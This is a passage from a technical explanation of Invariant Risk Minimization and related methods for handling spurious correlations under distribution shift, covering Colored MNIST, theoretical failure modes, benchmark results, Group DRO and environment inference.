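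The same thing can happen in the toxin example if two hospitals differ only in how much their patients' exposure varies. IRM would then keep fever as a feature, because the predictor that uses it is invariant and has lower error. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, with suitable environments, the causal parents are the unique minimal invariant set of features, but larger sets can also be invariant. Since IRM minimizes error, it will tend to choose a larger set when one is invariant.

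Arjovsky and colleagues had no such theorem for nonlinear models, such as neural networks. They were unable to formulate a nonlinear version of the diversity condition and prove that it almost always holds. Kamath and colleagues later proved a partial result for inputs and labels that take a limited number of values. If the environments belong to a family whose probabilities vary very smoothly with some underlying quantity, almost any two of them are enough for the original IRM objective. For the simplified version with a fixed classifier, their proof requires a continuous range of training environments.

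### Red and green digits

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on an enlarged version of the toxin example that replaced the exposure and the fever with ten variables each. They trained on three environments and, in some variants, added a hidden common cause or scrambled the inputs. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than either ERM or Invariant Causal Prediction in every variant.

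Colored MNIST is the experiment for nonlinear models. Its designers made each image as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label.
3. Start with a colour that matches the final label, then flip the colour with a probability of 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

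According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), each training environment has 25,000 images and the test environment has 10,000. Because of the flipped labels, no model that uses only the digit can be right more than 75% of the time on new images. The colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
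|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing once the colours were reversed. Its training accuracy was above 85%, which suggests it also memorized some of the images. IRM came within about six points of the greyscale model, whose designers had removed the colour by hand. Nobody had identified colour as the problem for IRM, and colour was a good clue in both of its training environments. Still, IRM probably used colour a little, because a model that ignored colour should do about equally well in training and in the test, as the greyscale model did. Arjovsky and colleagues also report that the invariance was imperfect, especially for the most extreme predictions, and suspect there were too few examples of those.

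The result depends heavily on the choice of settings. Kamath and colleagues report that the IRM network came from a random search, which selected the network with the highest worst-case accuracy across the three environments, including the test environment. The ERM settings were arbitrary. *Fishr* (2021), which reuses the IRM settings, reports that the search had 50 trials and produced a $\lambda$ of about 91,257, applied after 190 of the 501 training steps.

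A developer couldn't do this in practice, since the method is supposed to work without data from the target environment. Choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy in the training environments doesn't work either, because colour is the better clue there and a weak penalty looks best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, later ran a version of the test in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). IRM scored about 10% on the reversed colours when they chose its settings using the training environments, and about 65% when they used the test environment. So in the original experiment, the training data showed that colour varied, but the researchers relied partly on their knowledge of the test to decide how much that should matter.

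IRMv1 can also work on text when researchers build the environments carefully. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used three mechanisms to plant shortcuts in each of three text collections. They made each shortcut stronger in one training environment than in the other, and reversed it in the test. IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed test in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did worse in all nine on new texts like those in training, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Even a small difference between the environments often helped, but with no difference IRMv1 behaved like ERM.

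Another experiment used real biographies, where the task was to tell two professions apart. In one training environment, 99% of the people had the gender typical of their profession, and in the other, 80% did. When the test data reversed this association, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRMv1.

In a third experiment, the researchers inserted actors' names into film reviews, mostly Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A misleading name lowered ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points on average. With $\lambda$ at 10, the drop was 14.6 points and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%. With $\lambda$ at 100, the drop was 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%. The choice between these settings depends on how much accuracy is worth giving up to reduce the names' effect.

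### What people still supply

IRM requires people to supply the environments, though not to name the spurious feature. To build the two sets of biographies, Grunenwald and colleagues needed to know each person's gender and to decide that its link with profession should vary, which is close to naming the feature. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) says that people still mostly make this choice, selecting and modifying data according to their beliefs about what should stay constant. He quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who writes that there is no "golden recipe" for it.

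The same choice comes up in safety training for language models. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat different wordings of one request as environments, so that a model learns to refuse a harmful request even when it is disguised. They show that penalizing differences in performance can make the model worse on prompts with checkable answers, because doing worse on those prompts also narrows the gap. Their method therefore holds those prompts fixed as a reference and pulls the others towards them. The designers decide which wordings express the same intent and which prompts to trust.

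People must also have reason to believe that the relation they want is constant across the environments. In Colored MNIST it is, because the designers flipped 25% of the labels in every environment. If annotators had instead mislabeled 10% of the digits in one environment and 20% in the other, while the colour matched the label 75% of the time in both, IRM would have kept the colour and discarded the digit.

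Real data can break the assumption in less obvious ways. The sign on chest X-rays in the earlier example was much stronger evidence of pneumonia at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, only because the disease was more common at Mount Sinai. With these two hospitals as environments, IRM would treat the sign as unstable. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping label proportions equal across environments. IRM also cannot catch a feature that is stable but not permitted, such as the link between mentions of minority groups and online abuse.

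Finally, someone has to decide which future environments matter. In principle, Arjovsky and colleagues include every condition that a valid intervention could produce, even switching off the Sun. Most developers face a narrower range. On Colored MNIST, a developer who chose IRM would lose about 14 points of accuracy on new images if the colours stayed as they were in training, since following the colour gets 85% right and IRM got about 71% in training. The same choice would gain about 50 points if the colours reversed.

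## Where Invariant Risk Minimization fails

IRM does well on reversed colours only if it ignores colour, and it can fail to drop an unstable feature for several reasons. A better algorithm could prevent some of these failures. Others happen because the training environments don't contain enough information to identify the unstable features, and then only somebody who knows more about the target can help.

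### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues study a simple model in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and produces two groups of features,

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

Each feature has a bell-shaped distribution, centred on one value for one label and on the negative of that value for the other. The invariant features $z_c$ have the same averages and spread in every environment, while the $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ have averages and spread that vary between environments. The developer sees only a mixture of all the features but has unlimited data from $E$ environments, so small samples can't explain the failures.

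If the mixture and the representation are both linear, then apart from rare coincidences, IRM finds the best predictor based on the invariant features when the number of environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, its solution always uses some environmental features.

Suppose pictures of cows and camels come from two countries, and the background has two features, greenness and cloud cover, each with variance 1. In the first country, greenness averages 2 for cows and $-2$ for camels, and cloud cover averages 1 for cows and $-1$ for camels. In the second country, the two features swap averages. Each feature's averages therefore change between countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows and $-3$ for camels in both, with the same spread. The same classifier on the sum is optimal in both countries, so the sum passes IRM's test even though it describes only the background.

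A third country where both features average 1 for cows would rule out the sum, which would average 2 there. In general, a combination of environmental features with weights $p$ looks stable if

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, k$$

in every environment, for one constant $k$. Each environment adds an equation and each environmental feature adds a weight to adjust. Once there are more environments than features, the equations normally have no solution except to give every feature a weight of zero.

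The unstable combination can also predict the animal better than its shape does. In the example, the sum alone identifies the animal 98% of the time in both countries, while a shape that is a single invariant feature with average 1 and variance 1 identifies it 84% of the time. A predictor that uses only the sum would then pass IRM's test and beat the invariant predictor in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such predictors exist whenever $E \le d_e$, the environments' averages are linearly independent, the labels are roughly balanced and the combination is informative enough. In a country where both background features were reversed, the sum-only predictor would be right 2% of the time. The rule that IRM selects in this example uses both the shape and the sum, and ordinary training of a linear classifier gives the same rule.

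Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold for the number of environments is lower than the one in the original IRM paper. With 5 invariant and 10 environmental features, 11 environments are enough, whereas the earlier theorem required 14. But they also show that 10 are not enough, and they expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than there are environments available.

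For nonlinear models, such as neural networks, IRM can fail even with a large number of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that works as intended only near the training data. In the space of environmental features, the examples from each environment form two clusters, one for each label. The researchers place a ball around each cluster, large enough to contain almost all of its examples. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it uses every feature, as ERM would.

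IRMv1's penalty depends only on the training examples, and almost none of these lie outside the balls. With 100 environmental features and a ball radius 1.4 times the typical distance from the centre, fewer than four examples in a million fall outside. The penalty is negligible because it shrinks with the square of that share. The predictor also has a lower error than the invariant one on those few examples, so IRMv1's objective can favour it. In a new environment far from the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves as ERM would. If the environmental features' relation to the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong about 97.5% of the time.

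This proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it. A network that changes its rule exactly where the training data end seems contrived. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorize them. Still, the theorem shows that a near-zero penalty in training guarantees little about distant environments. A developer could add environments until they cover the whole range of possible targets, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ERM would then do as well as IRM.

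### What the practical version lets through

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure, which adding environments doesn't fix. It affects linear IRM, their name for the version of IRM that replaces the classifier with a single multiplier. IRMv1 becomes linear IRM when its penalty is infinitely strong.

The example treats the digit and the colour as two bits. Two numbers define each environment, the chance that the digit disagrees with the label and the chance that the colour does. The training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), and the test environment is (0.1, 0.9). The digit is therefore right 90% of the time everywhere, while the colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Unlike in Colored MNIST, the stable feature is also the more accurate predictor in training.

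The table shows what each method predicts when the digit is $+1$, and its loss, which is half the squared error.

| Method | Prediction, colour $+1$ | Prediction, colour $-1$ | Loss in training | Loss in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

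Linear IRM does worse than ERM in the test because it relies even more on the colour. If each prediction were reduced to a single label, the first three methods would all give the label the digit suggests, so each would be right 90% of the time. They differ only in confidence, which would matter to somebody who used the predictions as probabilities, for example to decide which patients to see first.

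To see why linear IRM accepts this predictor, write it as $w_1 D + w_2 C$, where $D$ is the digit and $C$ the colour. Let $a$ be the average of digit times label, which is 0.8, and let $b$ be the average of colour times label, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. No multiplier can improve the predictor in an environment if

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1 w_2 = a w_1 + b w_2.$$

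This must hold for both values of $b$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2a\,w_1 w_2 = w_2$, which has two kinds of solution. If $w_2 = 0$, the predictor ignores the colour, and it is either zero everywhere or 0.8 times the digit, which is the ideal answer. Otherwise,

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a} = 0.625, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}} \approx \pm 0.33.$$

These are the two extra solutions, and the one with the plus sign is the linear IRM predictor in the table. (Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM.)

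The extra solutions pass because their errors cancel in the one number that the method checks. In the first training environment, when the digit is $+1$, the label averages 0.946 if the colour is $+1$ and 0.385 if it is $-1$. Linear IRM predicts 0.956 and 0.294, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second. In the second environment, the averages are 0.929 and 0.5, so both errors are larger. They still cancel, so the predictor passes, although the full definition of invariance would reject it.

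The solutions don't depend on $b$, so these predictors pass in every environment where the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, including the test environment. Adding training environments therefore doesn't remove them, and linear IRM still selects the same one as long as the colour disagrees with the label less than about 28% of the time in each training environment. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ doesn't help either, because IRMv1 then moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the linear IRM predictor and relies increasingly on the colour.

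The extra solutions exist only if the digit agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time, or less than about 15%. In the original Colored MNIST, the benchmark that made IRM known, it agrees 75% of the time, so the problem could not have appeared there. For the logistic loss, which is more common in classification, the digit has to agree with the label more than about 92% of the time.

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits, each with 100 random choices of settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the new version, the extra solutions removed this advantage and the two were about equal, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 should be worse. IRMv1's failure was easier to see when the network processed the digit and the colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

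### More than one invariant predictor

Even the ideal version of IRM can select a poor predictor. Several predictors may be invariant, and IRM selects the one with the lowest training error, which may not be the best one outside the training environments.

Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, which can be pictured as lab tests for the same illness. Each test comes back positive, negative or unclear, and a clear result is right 65% of the time at every hospital. The first test gives a clear result for two thirds of patients everywhere. For the second, the share ranges from nearly all patients at some hospitals to almost none at others. A predictor that uses either test alone is invariant, but one that uses both is not, because the relationship between their results changes between hospitals.

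The first test has a loss of 0.47 at every hospital. The second test's loss varies by hospital from about 0.455 to 0.5, and a loss of 0.5 is no better than having no test. If the second test works unusually well at all of the training hospitals, IRM will choose it, even though it is almost useless at some others. This can happen even when the search for invariance succeeds. To choose the right test, a developer would have to know how often each test gives a clear result at the target hospital.

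A stricter definition would avoid this problem by requiring the representation and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment. Only the first test would meet this requirement. But no representation can meet it if the illness is more common at some hospitals than at others, so this definition would rule out useful predictors in many ordinary cases. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what is known about the full set of environments.

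### Small samples

All of these failures occur even with unlimited data. With a limited sample, exact invariance usually disappears because chance makes every relation differ a little between environments.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which the digit is right 75% of the time and the colour is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Both ideal and linear IRM choose the predictor based on the digit. To imitate sampling error, they changed the digit's reliability to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, and shifted the colour's by similar amounts. Errors of half a percentage point are typical with about 7,500 examples per environment. The best prediction is now 0.51 times the digit's value in the first environment and 0.49 times in the second, so the digit no longer passes an exact test of invariance. Linear IRM returned the predictor that always outputs zero, which passes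 in any environment.

IRMv1 works better because its penalty allows small differences. In this example, noise had little effect while $\lambda$ was small, but above a certain value of $\lambda$, IRMv1 abruptly switched to the zero predictor. A developer therefore needs a penalty strong enough to exclude the colour but weak enough to keep the digit. The right range depends on the amount of data and how much the colour varies, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

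### Results on benchmarks

The theory doesn't show how often these failures happen on real data. The best-known test is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into several environments, such as camera-trap sites, or photographs and sketches. The researchers held out one environment at a time, trained networks on the rest with each of nine methods, and repeated this with different settings, for a total of 45,900 networks.

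The table shows average percent accuracy on held-out environments. The researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy in either the training environments or, as an idealized comparison, the held-out environment.

| Images | ERM, chosen in training | IRM, chosen in training | ERM, chosen on target | IRM, chosen on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
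| DomainNet (photographs, sketches and other styles) | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average of all seven | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. When they chose them using the target, IRM's average was slightly higher than ERM's, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six collections it was 1.8 points lower. They suspect that ERM did so well because they used a larger network, more varied training images and more careful tuning than earlier studies had. They also argue that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings. This is a particular problem for IRM because its results depend so much on $\lambda$.

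Later tests had mixed results. Grunenwald and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on text, report that IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for handling changes in the mix of data sources, reports that results on this task also depended on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation was. In the tables about people discussed earlier, IRM was about eight points less accurate than an ordinary network when both used every feature.

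The strongest recent evidence for IRM comes from Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments, in which IRMv1 beat ERM on all nine reversed tests. These results fit the theory quite well. A planted shortcut is close to a single environmental feature, so two environments are enough by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count. Grunenwald's team also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which leaves much less room for a predictor whose rule changes outside the training data. They say that full fine-tuning still needs testing. Even in this favourable setting, when the task was to tell attorneys from paralegals and the link with gender reversed, IRMv1 only raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

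*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* retests coloured digits with different amounts of data, in a version where ERM also did fairly well. With 500 training images, accuracy under the shift was 69% for ERM, 72% for IRM and 82% for a model that saw only greyscale images. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%. The extra data raised accuracy far more than switching from ERM to IRM did. According to the paper's analysis, spurious signals are easiest to remove when they have few dimensions and shift strongly, as in Colored MNIST, and harder to remove when the shifts are subtle and high-dimensional, as in DomainBed.

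Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, attribute the failure to having too few training environments. They prove a result about how many are necessary for a small error in a new environment, and argue that this explains why other methods only match ERM on benchmarks such as DomainBed.

### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

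ERM's good results could also mean that using spurious features rarely lowers a model's accuracy on the benchmarks. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, predicting from the digit is more accurate than predicting from the colour only if the colour matches the label less than 75% of the time in the test. Above that level, relying on the colour gives higher accuracy, so the test can't show which model has avoided it.

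Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks don't properly test whether a model relies on spurious features. In these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one, a common pattern called "accuracy on the line". They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the non-causal correlations must reverse or become weak enough relative to noise.

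When Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading benchmark datasets, most still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work, says these included image datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS. The researchers recommend testing on datasets without the pattern and not averaging across datasets, since an average can hide the few that matter. In DomainBed, for example, with settings chosen on the target, IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST but by only 0.3 points on average across all seven collections.

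An average can hide the same problem within a single dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models did worse the better they did on the training distribution. They found coherent groups, some containing more than half of the test examples. A model can therefore score well overall and still fail systematically on a large share of cases. Because the researchers looked specifically for such groups, their results don't show how often a developer will meet one.

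Pretraining makes the results even harder to interpret. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that the huge datasets used to train current models may already include the image styles that are meant to be new in a benchmark. A model could then recognize sketches because it had seen many in training, so its success would be little evidence that it ignores unstable features.

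These criticisms weaken the case against IRM, but they don't show that it works. ERM is the better choice for the targets in most of the benchmarks, and many developers may face similar ones. But a hospital worried about missing collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube needs a test in which the tubes are absent. Somebody has to decide which situation a benchmark should represent before its results can count for or against a method.

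### What a better algorithm could repair

The gap between ideal and linear IRM is a fault in the method. The training data contain evidence against the extra solutions, because the average label for a given prediction differs between environments. In the two-bit example, comparing those averages would be enough to reject them. Kamath and colleagues call for practical methods that allow more flexible classifiers, which would make this comparison possible. For small samples, they suggest accepting a classifier whose error is within a fixed margin of the best one in each environment. This should keep the digit when its reliability varies by only half a point, though in 2021 they considered putting it into practice an open problem.

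Another repair deals with cases where the invariant feature completely determines the label. If an animal's shape always identifies it, also knowing whether there is grass doesn't change the average label for any shape. A representation that keeps both is therefore invariant, so IRM doesn't require the model to drop the grass. A 2021 method by Ahuja and colleagues, which *DeconDTN-Toolkit* summarizes, adds a limit on how much information the representation can carry. This favours keeping the shape alone, provided that the shape takes less information to encode than the shape and grass together.

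Other researchers have replaced IRM's condition altogether. VREx, for example, penalizes differences in error between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their results carry over to this and several similar methods, so it doesn't solve the problem of too few environments. It can also disagree with IRM about which feature to keep. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) works this out for the three-variable model behind the toxin example, depending on which sources of noise vary:

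| What differs between hospitals | Rule with equal errors everywhere |
|---|---|
| Only the thermometers | Exposure |
| Exposure and the thermometers | Exposure |
| Exposure and how patients react to it | Fever |
| How patients react and the thermometers | None |

The third row shows the original pair of hospitals, where IRM keeps the exposure even though its error doubles. The fever reading has an error of 1 at both hospitals, so a method that requires equal errors keeps the fever. Both methods work as designed. The exposure may be the safer choice if the next hospital has worse thermometers, but the fever is safer if its patients vary more in how they react. We can't tell from the two training hospitals which of these will happen, since their thermometers were equally good.

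The same is true of the example with two countries. Greenness plus cloud cover has the same relation to the label in both, and so does the animal's shape. An algorithm could exclude the sum by preferring single features to combinations. But that preference is an assumption about the world, and it would be wrong if the stable feature were a combination. Only data from a third country or some knowledge of animals could show which feature is spurious. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every method of this kind assumes an invariance that nobody can test in advance.

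One response is to make these assumptions explicit. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) starts from a causal diagram on which a person marks the relations that may differ in the target domain. Its method estimates a model's worst possible error across all targets consistent with the diagram and the training data, and searches for the model that minimizes this error. For coloured digits, the person marks the process that assigns the colour as one that may change. If they instead marked the process that links the digit to the label, the method would have to protect against a different set of targets, even with the same images.

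## Who divides the data into environments and groups

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) doesn't require anyone to mark which relations may change, but whoever divides the data into environments does so implicitly. The two-bit data show how much depends on this division. There, the digit matches the label 75% of the time and the colour matches it 85% of the time, so ordinary training (ERM) relies on the colour.

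Suppose an office labels each digit as low or high, with some mistakes, and a print shop then picks an ink that usually matches the label. Two offices and two print shops share the work evenly. The careful office mislabels 20% of the digits and the careless one 30%. The careful print shop picks the wrong ink for 10% of the labels and the careless one for 20%. Each image carries a tag for its office and another for its print shop. Of 10,000 images, we expect these numbers:

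| Images from | Digit and colour match the label | Only colour | Only digit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful print shop | 3,375 | 1,125 | 375 | 125 |
| Careless print shop | 3,000 | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |
| Careful office | 3,400 | 850 | 600 | 150 |
| Careless office | 2,975 | 1,275 | 525 | 225 |
| **Everywhere** | **6,375** | **2,125** | **1,125** | **375** |

The two print shops add up to the bottom row, as do the two offices, so the pooled data are the same whichever tag a developer uses. Dividing by print shop gives the two environments used earlier to explain IRM. The colour is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, so ideal IRM keeps the digit. If the developer divides by office, the colour is right 85% of the time at both offices, while the digit is right 80% of the time at one and 70% at the other, so ideal IRM keeps the colour. Using both features fails the test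 under either division. When both features are $+1$, for example, the chance that the label is $+1$ is 96% at one office and 93% at the other.

A cautious developer might use both tags and get four environments. Neither feature then has a constant relation to the label, so ideal IRM can do no better than guessing.

The digit is the safer feature if the next images will come from a new print shop, and the colour is safer if they will come from a new office. The theory behind IRM favours dividing the data by print shop here, because the offices' mistakes are part of the equation that produces the label, and that equation is supposed to stay the same. But a developer can only see this by knowing how the images were made.

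Lin and colleagues tested IRM on two image sets with these pooled proportions. They divided one set so that the colour varied and the other so that the digit varied. After the varying feature became unreliable, IRM got 66.4% right on the set where the colour varied and 84.7% on the other. Networks given only the stable feature got 72.1% and 85.0%.

### Training for the worst group

Other methods divide the data into groups and try to do well on the worst one. The best known is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. It solves

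$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \sum_{e} g_e R^e(f),$$

where $R^e$ is the error on group $e$ and the weights $g_e$ add up to 1. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest error, so training minimizes that group's error.

Waterbirds is a standard test set of pictures in which most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. Ordinary models do badly on the small groups, such as water birds on land. Group DRO can correct this if somebody has recorded the background of each training picture. Whoever chose to record the background had already decided that the model should not rely on it.

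The groups in the two-bit data could depend on whether the colour matches the label, on whether the digit matches the label, or on the print shop. The table shows each rule's accuracy on its worst group.

| Rule | Groups by colour match | Groups by digit match | Groups by print shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 0% | 85% | 80% |

Group DRO favours the digit when the groups are based on the colour, and the colour when they are based on the digit. It also favours the colour when the groups are the two print shops, although IRM would discard the colour given the same division. Group DRO prepares a model for new mixtures of the groups it was trained on, and in any mixture of these two print shops the colour is right at least 80% of the time. IRM guards against a third print shop where the colour could be much less reliable, because its reliability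 already differs between the first two. So a developer also has to decide whether the target will resemble a mixture of the training groups.

Group DRO no longer clearly improves on ordinary training for new populations. In Reddy and colleagues' 2026 slides, it did slightly worse than an ordinary network. However, that comparison used groups outside the training data, and Group DRO protects the worst-performing group within the training data.

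Labeling the group of every training example is expensive. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, needs group labels only for a small validation set, the examples kept aside for choosing a method's settings. It trains an ordinary model, gives extra weight to the examples this model got wrong, and trains again.

On the two-bit data, the ordinary model follows the colour and gets 1,500 of the 10,000 images wrong. If each of those now counts $k$ times, the colour matches the label in a share

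$$\frac{8500}{8500 + 1500k}$$

of the weighted data. The digit still matches in 75%, because it is as reliable on the model's mistakes as on the other images. The retrained model therefore switches to the digit once $k$ is above about 1.9. Above 17, it starts to predict the opposite of what the colour suggests.

A developer whose validation labels record the colour will choose a $k$ between 1.9 and 17, which gives 75% accuracy on the worst group. If the labels record the digit instead, the best choice is a $k$ below 1.9, which leaves the model following the colour and gives 85% on the worst group. The training data and the method are the same in both cases, so the few validation labels determine which feature the model uses.

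Training without any group labels has worked less well. Lin and colleagues also tested LfF, which learns from the mistakes of a simple network. It classified 21.2% of images correctly when the colour became unreliable and 74.2% when the digit did, so it had not learned to ignore the colour.

A program could also save labour by picking a few informative pictures for a person to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why spurious features make this hard. The program has to score unlabelled pictures, and a picture alone doesn't show whether the bird's shape or the background is the stable feature.

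### Inferring the environments

Sometimes nobody has recorded the environments, or privacy rules prevent it. Even when records include the hospital, the department and the scanner, it may be unclear which of these to divide by. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced EIIL, which Lin and colleagues later tested. It finds a division automatically:

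1. Train an ordinary model, or take an existing one, as a reference.
2. Keep the reference model fixed, and assign the training examples to two environments so as to make its IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on those environments, using IRM or Group DRO.

If the reference model uses only the colour, the most extreme division puts the 8,500 images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the other 1,500 in the second. The colour is then right 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, compared with 90% and 80% in the original environments. The digit is right 75% of the time in both new environments. On Colored MNIST, IRM was more accurate on the reversed colours with the inferred environments than with the original ones. On Waterbirds, EIIL improved accuracy on the worst group by 18% compared with ordinary training.

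The method in effect trains the new model to avoid whatever the reference model relied on, so it did very badly in Lin and colleagues' test, where the reference model relied on the right feature. Creager and colleagues say that the ideal division requires knowing the spurious feature beforehand or having a model that uses it.

A later method, in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023), alternates between inferring the environments and training the invariant model, so that each step can improve the other. Someone has to assume the graphical model it relies on, which describes how the environments relate to the rest of the data.

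Lin and colleagues' impossibility result applies to all such methods, so any that succeeds must be using some further assumption. Their own method, ZIN, asks for more information instead. The developer supplies an additional variable $Z$ for each example, such as the time, the location or some other record that came with the data. ZIN then learns a function $\rho$ that uses $Z$ to assign each example to one of $K$ environments, or partly to several. The objective is

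$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho,k}(w,\Phi) - R_{\rho,k}(w_k,\Phi)\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ and $w$ are the representation and the shared classifier, as in IRM, and $w_k$ is a separate classifier for environment $k$. Each term in the sum measures how much $w_k$ improves on $w$ in environment $k$. The maximization finds the division into environments that makes these improvements largest, and the minimization finds a representation that makes them small.

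On the two-bit data, let $Z$ be the print shop's tag and the loss half the squared error. The best shared prediction from the colour is 0.7 times its value. Fitting each print shop separately would change the multiplier to 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other, for a total gain of 0.005. The digit has no gain, so with a large enough $\lambda$ ZIN keeps the digit. If $Z$ is instead the office's tag, the digit has the gain of 0.005 and the colour has none, so ZIN keeps the colour.

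ZIN reduces what a developer has to know. In the hospital records that changed with a new computer system in 2008, someone who had only the records' dates could in principle use ZIN to find the change. Lin and colleagues report that ZIN did better than EIIL and about as well as IRM with the true environments. But they prove that $Z$ must meet certain conditions and that ZIN fails when $Z$ doesn't meet them. Whoever chooses $Z$ has to judge whether it tracks changes in the unwanted relation without tracking changes in the wanted one.

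The stable feature may be hard to find even with the right environments. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with several environments where it is computationally hard to find a direction that is both invariant and predictive. Many other directions are invariant but useless for prediction.

### Testing a model after training

A developer may also want to know which features an existing model relies on. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test that needs no retraining, but does need data from at least three labeled environments. One environment serves as a reference. For each feature $j$ and each other environment $e$, the test replaces the feature's values with random draws from the reference environment and records the average change in the model's output, $s_j(e)$. The normalized sensitivity ratio is

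$$\mathrm{NSR}_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_e[s_j(e)]}{\big(\mathrm{Mean}_e[s_j(e)]\big)^2}.$$

A ratio of zero means that the replacement has the same effect in every environment. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that in linear models, causal features have a ratio of zero and spurious ones a positive ratio. The proof assumes that the environments differ only in the averages of the spurious features and are not all equally far from the reference. If one hospital's instruments read one unit too high and another's one unit too low, compared with a correct reference, the ratio is zero even though the feature is spurious, whereas IRM would detect the problem.

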